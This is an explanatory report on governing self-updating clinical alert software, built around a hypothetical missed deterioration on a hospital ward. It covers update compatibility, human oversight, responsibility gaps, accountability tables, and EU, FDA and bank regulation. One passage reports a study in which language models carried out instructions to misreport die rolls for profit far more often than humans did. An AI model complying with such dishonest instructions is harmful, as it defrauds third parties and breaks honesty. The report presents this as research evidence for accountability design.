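After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. For some players, the updated Marvin failed only on some of the objects it had failed on before, such as small blue squares, and their earnings improved. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right. These players took time to learn the new pattern and earned less than players whose Marvin had never been updated, even though their own Marvin was more accurate.

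The game's payoffs show how this can happen. Before the update, a player who knew the pattern perfectly would accept the 80 per cent of advice that was right and earn an average of 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. Suppose the updated Marvin gets all the old problem cases right, but its 15 per cent of errors now fall among the objects that the player trusts it on. If she sticks to her old rule, she earns

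0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents

per object. She loses almost everything she gained from her experience, even though the AI has improved.

Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors. On the ward, Tuesday night's update cut the number of known deteriorations caught from 32 to 29, so its score among patients who deteriorated was 29/32 = 0.91. A hospital that calculated only the overall score would miss this problem. That score would be close to 1, because most patients do not deteriorate and a higher threshold causes no new false alarms.

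An example in the paper shows the same weakness. A doctor has learned to trust a system on elderly patients and has stopped checking its output for them. An update then raises the system's accuracy from 95 to 98 per cent, but all the new version's errors are on elderly patients. If it makes 20 errors in 1,000 patients, all on cases the old version got right, the score is 930/950 = 0.98, which looks excellent even though the doctor is unlikely to catch any of those errors. Organisations should calculate the score separately for each group of cases that staff check differently.

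Compatibility also shows when an update misses patients the old version caught, which the fixed reference does not. Suppose the old and new versions each catch 32 of 46 deteriorations, but only 26 patients are on both lists. Sensitivity is unchanged, so the update passes. But its compatibility is 26/32 = 0.81, because it misses six patients whom nurses would have expected the alert to catch.

Ordinary retraining can produce very incompatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. The second version was always more accurate, but compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. A score of 0.40 means the new model got 60 per cent of the old one's correct cases wrong. A model trained on only 200 cases is unusually weak, so two mature versions of a product would probably agree more.

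The paper's remedy is to add a training penalty for each case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Up to a point, this improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but beyond that there was a real trade-off. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) reports a later test of adjusting the penalty to the cases each user sees. In one dataset, where groups of records such as husbands or unmarried people stood in for users, the best version improved the trade-off by 4 to 61 per cent, depending on the group. This was a test of models, so it does not show whether real users would notice the difference.

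These results all concern a single update. The players had 75 objects to learn Marvin's habits before the change and 75 afterwards. On a ward with 20 alerts a day spread over several shifts, each nurse sees only a handful before the next nightly update, so she may never learn where the current version fails. This is another reason to release changes monthly. Each release should come with a short notice listing which patients will no longer trigger a page.

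### Conditions under which oversight works

An overseer is most useful when she has information that the system lacks. A nurse at the bedside can see that a patient is grey and confused. If she works from a control room and sees only the alert's five readings, she has little basis for disagreeing with the score. It also helps if she forms her own view first. Green, who is sceptical of most remedies, cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to record a preliminary decision before seeing its advice. At the start of a shift, nurses could note how worried they are about each patient before the software shows any scores.

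The hospital also has to direct the nurse's limited time to the right cases. If she picked 20 of the shift's 960 scores at random, her chance of picking any particular one would be about 2 per cent. She would do better to look at patients the program has stopped flagging. On Thursday, the original threshold would have triggered 11 alerts that the new one did not. Reviewing them at 90 seconds each would have taken less than 17 minutes and would have covered the patient whose alert was missed.

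Staff need to be able to use their formal authority over the system in practice. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting AI output quickly. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each override, which may deter careless overrides but also makes it easier to agree with the system than to override it. A hospital that wants honest disagreement could ask staff for a brief reason on a sample of cases, whether they accept or override the output. The nurse in charge at night should also be able to pause the system's updates without first finding a manager.

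People who rely on a system get less practice at the judgement they would need to correct it, which Gaube and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Regular assessments without the software would keep nurses in practice and show whether their unaided judgement is getting worse.

A hospital can test its overseers, as the mammogram researchers did. It could give nurses a set of past cases with the alert's advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and count how many errors they correct and how often they wrongly reject good advice. It should compare the results with those of the alert alone and the nurses alone, and repeat the test after a major update. If nurses miss half the errors, the hospital shouldn't treat their review as a reason to loosen the limits on what the program may change.

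## Who answers for a bad recommendation?

The nurse on duty could not have caught Thursday's missed alert, because nothing on the ward showed her that the alert threshold had changed. The safety committee has to question someone else. It can establish what happened from its records, but not who should have prevented it.

### Should people answer for what they cannot control?

Accountants have argued about a version of this question for decades. Under the controllability principle, organisations and individuals should be judged only on what they can influence, as Stockholm School of Economics' *What is controllability in municipality governance?* explains. The principle is meant to be fair and to keep people motivated. *Application of the controllability principle and managerial performance* reports a survey of 440 managers in which the principle affected performance only through how managers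 saw their roles, in particular whether their duties were unclear or in conflict. The survey found no significant effect among top-level managers, apparently because they cope better with things they can't control.

Critics think managers should answer for some outcomes they don't fully control. Zureich (2023), in *The (un)controllability principle*, argues that people with a goal attend only to information that seems relevant to it, and that factors outside their control seem relevant only if they are held accountable for them. In his experiment, participants made better decisions when their pay depended partly on such factors, even though this weakened their financial incentive. The benefit was larger when the factors were more informative. Simons and Dávila (2021), in *How Top Managers Use the Entrepreneurial Gap to Drive Strategic Change*, followed the German company Henkel from 2008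 to 2013, when its senior managers deliberately held people accountable for more than they controlled in order to encourage initiative.

What counts as controllable is also often unclear. *What Is This Thing Called Controllability?* (Chua, Graaf and Kraus, 2026) examines the redesign of a system for measuring the performance of Swedish municipalities. The people involved alternated between a narrow and a broad reading of the controllability principle, and the resulting system could not measure performance on complex environmental and social problems.

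The same could happen on the ward. On a narrow reading, the manager controls the limit of 20 alerts a day but not how ill the patients are, so nobody answers for missed patients. On a broad reading, the manager answers for the number of missed patients because he or she can influence it by raising the limit or asking for more staff. The broad reading seems right for the manager, who would learn something useful from studying the missed patients and could act on it. It would be wrong for the nurse, who could not have changed the threshold however hard she tried.

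### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The manager is only one of many people who contributed to Thursday's threshold. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author, described in 1996. One is this problem of many hands. The others are that people treat software errors as unavoidable "bugs", that they blame the computer, and that software companies use their terms of service to own a product without being liable for it.

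Machine learning makes the problem of many hands worse because developers build on other people's models and toolkits. If a general-purpose component causes harm in a particular use, its maker may have failed to state its limits, or the buyer may have failed to check them. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem.

Errors are also easier to excuse when a model is statistical. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 per cent. Its developers can dismiss any wrong diagnosis as part of the other 6 per cent. The ward's supplier could try the same defence, since the settings in force on Thursday caught only 61 per cent of known deteriorations in testing. But the replay showed that the system would have caught this patient on Monday, so the miss came from three identifiable changes, not the model's ordinary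 error.

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that there may be nobody to hold responsible for what a learning machine does. He starts from the view that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be able to act on them. With an ordinary machine, the manual describes how it will behave, and an operator who uses it accordingly takes over responsibility from the manufacturer unless the machine is faulty. A learning machine changes its own rules in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do. One of his examples is a lift that learns from traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer did not choose that behaviour and could not have foreseen it. Matthias concludes that society must either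 give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

According to *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022), some philosophers hold that an algorithm, however complicated, is a tool whose behaviour reflects the decisions of its designers and users. Others would give the machine itself some form of responsibility or legal personality, but this proposal has met strong opposition. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) doubts that it is clear when responsibility gaps occur or why they would matter. Champagne replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody.

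For an organisation, the more useful replies divide the problem into parts. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, separate culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. On the ward, these correspond roughly to who deserves blame, who can explain the event to the family, who answers to the public, and who had a duty to prevent it. Even if nobody deserves blame, the hospital can still give someone each of the other three responsibilities. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* defends the idea that people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by AI simply by declaring it, much as they give consent, but rejects the stronger idea that they can volunteer for blame and punishment.

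Matthias also asks for more foresight than responsibility usually requires. Anyone who read the updating rule could have predicted that a program set only to limit alerts would at some point stop alerting for sick patients, even though nobody could have predicted that it would miss this patient on this Thursday. Matthias allows in a footnote, as a separate point, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings, and this is the main point for the ward.

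*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) makes a stricter, mathematical argument for the responsibility gap. It sets four conditions for dividing responsibility fairly: anyone given a share must have contributed to the outcome, nobody's share may exceed what they could foresee, at least one party must bear a meaningful share, and the shares must add up to the whole. The paper proves that, in its model, no division can meet all four once the artificial agents are autonomous enough and people and machines influence each other in a loop. More oversight or auditing does not help unless the machines also become less autonomous.

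Suppose, to simplify, that the supplier and the hospital could each foresee 40 per cent of the risk. Their shares can then add up to at most 80 per cent, which leaves nobody responsible for the other 20 per cent. But the proof depends on tying responsibility to foresight, and organisations can drop that condition. Courts already do something similar under joint and several liability, which Tibebu and Shemtaga mention as a precedent. It lets an injured person recover the full damages from any one of several wrongdoers. A hospital can likewise decide in advance that a named person will answer for whatever is left over.

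### How blame reaches the nearest person

If nobody decides in advance who answers for a bad recommendation, blame often falls on whoever was closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In this case, though, the technology and the organisation behind it are protected at the operator's expense.

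One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators believed there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error within two weeks. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full while the cooling water drained away. The plant's managers had also put up with a recurring blockage for weeks instead of shutting down the reactor to fix it.

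Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. When Elish wrote, the safety driver was facing possible criminal charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Her inattention and the Three Mile Island operators' mistakes were real faults, but Elish argues that focusing on them can hide the role of the people who designed the system and set the working conditions.

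The same could easily happen on the ward. It is simpler to say that a nurse failed to check on a deteriorating patient than to explain the role of three nightly updates and a limit approved in March. An update record that names the manager lets the committee find the second explanation, but only if someone is willing to read the record.

### Accountability that follows control

Grote, Parker and Crowston offer the fullest theory of how to avoid such mismatches. They argue that risks grow when one person has control and another is accountable, because the accountable person cannot prevent a bad outcome and the person who could has little reason to try. Control without accountability and accountability without control often occur together, because someone with control has passed the accountability on.

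As a system becomes more autonomous and adaptive, its users lose control over it first and its developers later. Accountability should move in the same direction:

| The system | Who answers for its outcomes | Who answers for how it works | What senior managers answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: programmed, or trained with few parameters | users | developers | giving users and developers the power they need |
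| Medium: many parameters, but frozen | developers | developers | backing the developers, and stopping users from misusing the control they have left |
| High: keeps learning from new data | developers | developers, or their senior managers if the developers cannot control it | monitoring and feedback in both organisations |

Each entry applies only if the people named have the means to exercise control. Users of a simple system, for instance, must be able to understand it, have time to think, and be free to go against its advice without being punished. In the extreme case, senior managers push developers, for competitive reasons, to build something at the limit of what they can manage. The managers should then answer for both the outcomes and how the system works.

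Developers who answer for outcomes may design systems differently. Grote and colleagues cite a study of a competition to build chatbots for Amazon's Alexa, in which most teams relied on scripted rules instead of language models to keep conversations within acceptable limits. Developers can also freeze a system or set an operating envelope for it.

The table is a starting point for negotiation. Users, developers and their managers first agree on who controls what and who is accountable for what when they define the problem the system should solve, and they revise that agreement as the system and their experience of it change. Grote and colleagues expect better results if the parties decide jointly than if one firm dictates the terms. They also want the parties to look for joint gains, because otherwise each will try to get as much control and as little accountability as possible. For example,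 a supplier that makes its alert easier to understand gives up some secrecy but may face fewer claims.

Sharing information and trying to see the other side's position should make such agreements more likely. In one example, researchers and a public health agency built a tool for tracing Covid-19 contacts. After long consultation, they chose a model that everyone involved could understand over one that was slightly more accurate but much more complex.

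### Weaknesses of the theory

Nobody has tested the theory directly. Grote and colleagues state it as six propositions for future research, and their examples don't show that organisations which follow the propositions have fewer accidents. Zureich's experiment also suggests that accountability can come before control, since people who are made accountable for something may then learn how to influence it. An organisation that waits for control before assigning accountability could therefore wait too long.

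The levels in the table combine how hard a system is to understand with how often it changes, but a system can be easy to understand and still change often. The ward's threshold rule is simple enough for anyone to read, which would put it at the low level and make the nurse accountable for outcomes, even though the rule changes every night without her knowledge. The underlying principle is a better guide here than the table, because it bases accountability on who could have understood and influenced Thursday's threshold.

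The principle could also reward people for giving up control. A manager who never opens the update records knows less about the system and could claim to be less accountable for it. An organisation can prevent this by making people answer for the control their position gives them, whether or not they use it.

Unequal bargaining power is a harder problem. Grote and colleagues acknowledge that powerful parties often get better terms at others' expense, and mention that Uber has refused to disclose the algorithms that match and evaluate its drivers. They hope a shared norm of accountability will persuade powerful parties to accept their part. That may work between organisations of similar size, but a small hospital has little to offer a supplier with hundreds of customers. The nurse, who has the least power, probably takes no part in the negotiation.

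Finally, when everyone shares accountability, nobody may be answerable. If the hospital and the supplier are "jointly accountable" for updates, each can assume the other checked Tuesday night's update. The hiring example from Gaube and colleagues had the same weakness. Grote and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. They distinguish the duty to show what one did, the duty to perform a task, and legal liability, and note that different people can hold each. Many people can therefore contribute to a decision while only one has to explain it to the committee.

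### What experiments show about blame and delegation

Few experiments have tested how people divide blame between humans and algorithms. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) describes two, each with 200 participants, on bail decisions. Participants blamed an AI system about as much as a human who had done the same task. But they assigned the human more of the duties that come with a role, such as making sure things go well in future. They also expected both the AI and the human to justify their decisions. If the public reacts this way to a real case, some of the blame could fall on a machine that can't change its conduct or make amends.

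People can escape blame by passing a decision to someone else. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Bartling and Fischbacher let one player either choose between a fair and an unfair division of money or hand the choice to a second player. When the second player chose the unfair division, the people who lost out mostly punished that player and largely spared the one who had delegated. The experiment involved only humans, but managers who leave an unpleasant choice to a program may avoid blame in the same way.

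Delegation can change what people ask for, too. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had participants roll a die ten times and report the results, with a payment of one cent for a one, two cents for a two and so on. They could therefore earn more by lying. Some participants reported the results themselves, and others had a machine do it. The researchers varied how they instructed the machine:

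| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximise accuracy" and "maximise profit" | about 15% |

The less precisely people had to spell out the cheating, the more of them cheated. The results were almost the same in a first study with 597 participants and a second with 801, where people could choose whether to delegate.

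In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human or a machine. In the die-rolling task, they did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans, and in a tax-reporting task the difference was small. But when the instructions called for full cheating, human agents complied in roughly 25 to 40 per cent of cases, even though refusing cost them money, while machines complied in roughly 60 to 95 per cent. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are now old, so current models may comply more or less often. Warnings in the instructions reduced compliance, and an explicit ban on misreporting in the specific task reduced it most.

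"Keep alerts below 20 a day" is the same kind of instruction as the dial, although the ward's managers were not cheating, and these experiments involved small sums and no committee that could demand an explanation. A manager would probably have hesitated to write "do not page a nurse for patients who score 0.33", but the limit on alerts had that effect on Thursday without anyone having to say so. Anyone who sets a goal for an adaptive system should therefore also have to write down its expected downsides, in this case the number of extra patients the alert will miss.

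### An allocation for the ward

The hospital can use these arguments to draw up a short list of named people who answer for a bad recommendation. In this hypothetical example, the supplier built the model and the program that updates it, and the hospital chose the settings.

| Matter | Who answers | What that person needs | Who asks the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the alert, and how many missed patients are acceptable | medical director | regular figures on missed patients; power to withdraw the system | hospital board |
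| Change limits, including the limit on alerts | operations manager | test results for each proposed limit; power to change it | safety committee |
| Each automatic update | duty analyst | the update record every morning; power to reverse the update | operations manager |
| Whether the updating program works as specified | supplier's product manager | fault reports from the hospital | hospital, under the contract |
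| Response to an alert | nurse who receives the page | time, the patient's readings, freedom to disagree | nurse in charge |
| Switching off | nurse in charge of the shift | a button that works at night; a practised fallback | safety committee |

Automatic updates are meant to take effect without anyone approving them first, but someone should be accountable for each one by the next morning. The analyst who reads the record and leaves the new threshold of 0.35 in place answers for that decision, even without having chosen the threshold.

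The nurse in charge should be able to switch the alert off without asking anyone, because a delay could harm patients. Switching it back on is less urgent and should require the medical director's agreement. The hospital should not penalise a nurse who switches it off in good faith and turns out to be wrong, or nurses will be reluctant to switch it off.

Each row lists one accountable person, with a deputy to cover holidays. If the hospital can't give that person what the third column requires, it should hold whoever withheld it accountable instead. For example, an analyst who is allowed to read the updates but not reverse them can be held accountable only for reporting problems.

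### Three lines and a named senior manager

Banks and many other large organisations divide these duties among "three lines". The staff and managers who run an activity are responsible for its risks. A separate risk function sets standards, gives advice and challenges their decisions. Internal audit checks both and reports to the board, so that neither can suppress its findings. The Institute of Internal Auditors, which promotes the model, dropped "defence" from the model's name in 2020, partly to stress that the lines should also cooperate.

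At the hospital, the operations manager, the analyst and the nurses run the alert. The clinical risk team should have asked in March why there was a limit on alerts but none on missed patients. Internal audit would sample nights and check that someone had read the update records, that the risk team had reviewed the limits, and that replay worked. It would not judge the threshold. The risk team has to stay out of the original choice, because it would be badly placed to challenge the limit of 20 if it had helped to pick it. In a small hospital where only one person understands the model, this separation may require an outside reviewer.

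The three lines model can also recreate the problem of many hands. In 2013 the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which investigated the banks after the financial crisis, concluded that the model had given a false sense of security and blurred responsibility. Front-line staff could leave concerns about risk to the risk function, which lacked the standing to stop them.

The commission wanted regulators to be able to hold individual senior people to account, and the UK's Senior Managers Regime for banks began in 2016. A bank must give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can act against the manager personally, but it must show that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of a person in that position. This is a compromise on the controllability principle, because the manager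 answers for everything in the area, including what subordinates and suppliers do, but is punished only for failing to use the control that came with the job.

Regulators have applied the regime to technology managers. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, a UK financial regulator, fined the former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, £81,620. The bank had moved its customers' data to a new computer system in 2018, and many customers then had trouble using their accounts. A supplier had built and run the system, but the regulator found that the manager had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that the bank supervised the supplier and tested its assurances that it was ready.

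A hospital can copy the written statement without waiting for a law. The medical director could sign one sentence accepting responsibility for the ward alert, including changes it makes by itself. The survey of 440 managers gives some support for choosing someone that senior, since senior managers seemed better able to cope with factors outside their control. But the medical director could end up signing for dozens of systems, with no time to look at any of them, and still take the blame when one fails.

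### Thursday's missed alert, name by name

Suppose these duties had been in place since March, and the patient collapsed late on Thursday evening. Doctors already have a format for reviewing such a case, the morbidity and mortality conference. Bao and colleagues describe clinicians there asking what was known at each step and why someone did or did not order a test. The committee can ask the same questions about each person in the table.

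It starts with the nurse, because she was closest, and finds that no page went out. She therefore doesn't have to explain how she responded to an alert, but she still answers for her ordinary work. If the patient was due for a routine check at 21:00, she has to say whether she did it and what she saw.

The analyst read Tuesday night's update record on Wednesday morning. It showed that the new threshold would miss more patients, and the control chart showed Tuesday's sudden rise in alerts. The analyst could have reversed the update but instead emailed the operations manager, who replied that the program would probably settle down. The analyst has to explain why they did not restore the old threshold while they waited for an answer. An analyst who had never reversed an update might well have felt unable to, and the committee should find out whether anyone had made clear that analysts were allowed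 to do so.

The operations manager has two decisions to explain to the committee. In March, they approved a limit on alerts without limiting how far the threshold could rise. On Wednesday, they left a threshold of 0.35 in force after a warning. Blaming the algorithm would not explain either decision. A good explanation of the first might be that the nurses were ignoring alerts and that the risk team had seen and accepted an estimate of how many more patients would be missed. If no such estimate exists, its absence is the most serious of the week's failures.

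The supplier can show by replay that its program followed the specification. It must still say whether it warned the hospital that a busy day would raise the threshold, and whether other hospitals had reported the same problem. The medical director answers for the decision behind the limit, which was to staff the ward with enough nurses to handle about 20 alerts a day.

Different records would lead the committee to different people:

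| What the records show | Who has to answer first |
|---|---|
| A page reached the nurse and she did not come | the nurse, and then whoever set her workload |
| The program moved the threshold beyond an approved range | the supplier |
| The analyst saw the warning and told nobody | the analyst |
| Nobody had the job of reading the update records | the medical director |
| The risk team objected in March and the manager overruled it | the manager, and then the medical director if the objection went that far |

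The consequences should depend on what the answers reveal. A manager who made a reasonable choice with poor information may only have to set a range for the threshold and report back in a month. A manager who hid the test results should expect disciplinary action. One person must also explain the event to the family, so that they don't have to visit six people to learn what happened, and the medical director is the natural choice.

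### Liability between the hospital and the supplier

If the family sues, a court will instead ask whether someone broke a legal duty and whether that breach caused the harm. In many countries an employer is liable for its staff's negligence, so the family would normally sue the hospital rather than the nurse or the manager. Causation could be hard to prove, because many courts require the claimant to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. If early treatment prevents half of all deteriorations, as in the earlier hypothetical group, the family's case would be exactly at that threshold.

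A new European Union Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will change the supplier's position for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules. The directive treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for injury that a defect causes, without proof of negligence. When a court judges whether a product is defective, it must consider the effects of the product's ability to keep learning after release. The manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after release if it came from an update or from learning under the manufacturer's control. Matthias's gap matters less for compensation under these rules, because the family does not have to prove that the supplier could have predicted Thursday's threshold.

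The hospital could be treated as the manufacturer if it substantially modified the alert outside the supplier's control, for instance by retraining the model for a purpose the supplier never intended. Choosing an alert limit from the supplier's menu would probably not count as a substantial modification. If the hospital and the supplier are both liable for the same damage, the family can claim the full amount from either, and the two can then divide it between themselves. The directive does not let a supplier use its contract to exclude its liability to the injured patient.

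The directive also helps claimants obtain evidence that only the supplier holds. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the defendant can try to rebut this. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on negligence claims involving AI but withdrew the proposal in 2025, so national law still governs those claims. In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

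The contract between the hospital and the supplier decides who ends up paying much of the cost. It should say who pays for harm from an automatic update that stayed within the approved limits, because neither side will see that as its own mistake. Whoever sets the limits is in the best position to prevent such harm, and on this ward that is the hospital. If a supplier insists on setting them, it should pay.

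## What do the law and supervisors require?

Liability rules determine who pays after a system has caused harm. Regulators try to act earlier, usually by examining a product before it goes on sale, but this is difficult when the system adapts. The ward's supplier would have to apply 365 times a year if every new threshold needed approval, but if it needed approval only once, its certificate would soon be out of date. Each set of rules therefore has to specify how much a system can change itself before it needs approval again.

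The European Union's AI Act and the FDA let a manufacturer plan future changes and have them assessed along with the original product. Bank supervisors in Canada and the UK mostly leave each bank to decide which changes are material. US bank supervisors now offer advice they don't enforce.

### Planned changes under the EU's AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include tools for hiring and credit scoring, and many systems that form part of regulated products such as medical devices. In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

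Under the amended AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification" (text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's purpose. For systems that keep learning, the Act exempts changes to the system "and its performance" that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

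The mention of performance matters for systems like the ward alert. A supplier might write only that a program will adjust the threshold to limit the number of alerts, which describes the change but not its effect on patients. To use the exemption, the supplier should arguably also state how many more deteriorations the alert may miss. But the Act doesn't specify how precise the description must be, so a supplier could try to cover almost any change with a broad one. The European Commission has to issue guidelines on substantial modification. Its AI Office was still developing them in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

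An independent "notified body" examines the plan for most medical software as part of the device assessment, but providers of hiring and credit tools assess their own systems. The company that sells a credit score therefore decides which changes to plan and, later, whether an update stayed within the plan. A national authority can check the company's documents, but nobody outside the company has to approve them first.

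An organisation that uses a system (the Act's "deployer") can also take on the provider's duties by making a substantial modification. A hospital could take on these duties if it retrained the ward alert in a way the supplier had not planned. The supplier would then have to give the hospital technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing.

Older systems may escape these rules for a long time. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the duties start, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. The Act doesn't define a significant change. A supplier could argue that moving a threshold every night under the same procedure isn't one, which gives suppliers a reason to launch before the duties start. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

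### The FDA's change control plans

In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan have three parts. The examples show what these parts might contain for the ward alert.

| Part of the plan | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
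| Description of modifications | the changes the manufacturer intends to make | the threshold may move every night, but only between 0.27 and 0.33 |
| Modification protocol | how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change | test on a fixed set of past patients; reject any version whose sensitivity is more than 0.015 below the reference |
| Impact assessment | the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks | fewer needless alerts, against the number of extra patients missed |

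Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each. Manufacturers can submit a plan through any of the three main routes to the US market, which cover devices similar to an existing one, new types of device with low or moderate risk, and high-risk devices.

A plan can cover both automatic updates and updates that people release. The manufacturer has to state which it intends, and whether every copy of the device will change in the same way or each site's copy will adapt separately. The ward alert would change automatically and separately at each hospital. This combination is probably the hardest to justify, because the manufacturer would have to show in advance that its tests work on data from hospitals it has never seen. An automatic gate such as AEGIS could run those tests, but the manufacturer would still have to justify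 the gate's limits to the FDA.

The ordinary rules still apply to changes outside the plan. The manufacturer needs a new submission if such a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it substantially changes the device's intended use. It also generally needs one to widen the plan, because otherwise it could obtain a narrow plan and later loosen the limits. The manufacturer may not release an update under the plan if the update fails the plan's tests.

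The guidance contains only recommendations, but the plan has legal force once the FDA authorises it. Congress gave the agency explicit power to authorise such plans in 2022. Compared with the AI Act, the US approach describes a good plan more clearly, and a regulator reads the plan before the product goes on sale. Both approaches depend on the manufacturer foreseeing which changes it will want to make.

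### Banks that set their own test

Bank supervisors expect a bank to have its own process for approving credit and fraud models. They examine whether that process works, but don't usually approve each model themselves. So the bank has to decide when a model has changed enough to go through the process again.

Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), addresses self-learning models most directly. Its *Guideline E-23* (2025) takes effect on 1 May 2027 for all federally regulated banks and insurers, in proportion to their size and risk. Under the guideline, modifications to a model, including changes to its parameters, should prompt a review. Read literally, this would require a review after every nightly update. Institutions asked how they could approve a model that is always changing. OSFI replied, in the letter accompanying the guideline, that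 they should set internal criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed, and that approval should come before a change takes effect.

OSFI suggests no values for these criteria. An institution could base them on the size of a parameter change, the number of customers who would get a different decision, or the drop in accuracy on a fixed test. The number of changed decisions would often be the best choice, because a tiny parameter change can alter the decisions for many customers whose scores are close to the cut-off.

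Criteria applied only to individual updates would miss the slow decline that Feng and colleagues call bio-creep. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority raises this danger in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which introduced its supervisory statement SS1/23. It expects banks to manage the risk that small recalibrations add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A bank's criteria should therefore cover each update and the total change since the last fully tested version.

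The UK principles have applied since May 2024, but only to firms allowed to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The principles set expectations rather than legal rules. Smaller banks must still manage the risks of their models under general risk management requirements.

The US agencies say less about models that change themselves. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). It says that the timing of validation depends partly on how often and how much a model changes, and that a bank should consider recalibrating or rebuilding a model that performs much worse than expected. It does not specify when a series of automatic changes requires a new validation.

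SR 26-2 also states that it is not enforceable. A bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that reason alone, but the agencies can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor control of models. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies describe as new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore covers a traditional credit model that a bank retrains once a year but not a lending assistant built on a supplier's language model, even though the supplier may change that model without notice. The bank should still choose suitable controls for the assistant under its general risk policies, but SR 26-2 doesn't specify them. Canada's guideline covers AI models generally, and the UK's definition of a model includes those that produce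 recommendations or other non-numerical output.

Rented and purchased models are difficult to manage under all three approaches because the supplier decides when to update them. Institutions asked OSFI for a grace period so they could validate a supplier's update after it went live. OSFI refused, but it allows an exceptions policy under which an institution can use a model for limited purposes before validation is complete. The UK regulator accepts that suppliers need not disclose trade secrets, but expects a bank to have enough documentation to validate its own use of the model. A bank that can neither delay an update nor get that documentation would have to restrict the model's use or find another supplier.

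### When changes affect workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive uses a different test, based on the people a system manages. It covers digital labour platforms, such as food delivery and taxi apps, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A platform must tell workers about its automated monitoring and decision systems, including the main parameters behind decisions. It must inform them again before making changes that affect their working conditions, the organisation of their work or the monitoring of their performance. It must also inform and consult workers' representatives about substantial changes in how it uses these systems.

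The directive doesn't specify whether every automatic adjustment counts. Suppose a delivery platform's program gives more weight each week to how quickly couriers accept orders. Each adjustment may be too small to change anyone's work, but after several weeks the couriers slowest to accept may get no evening shifts. It would then be hard to deny that the changes had affected working conditions. The UK bank regulator describes the same problem, and a sensible platform would measure the total change since it last informed its workers.

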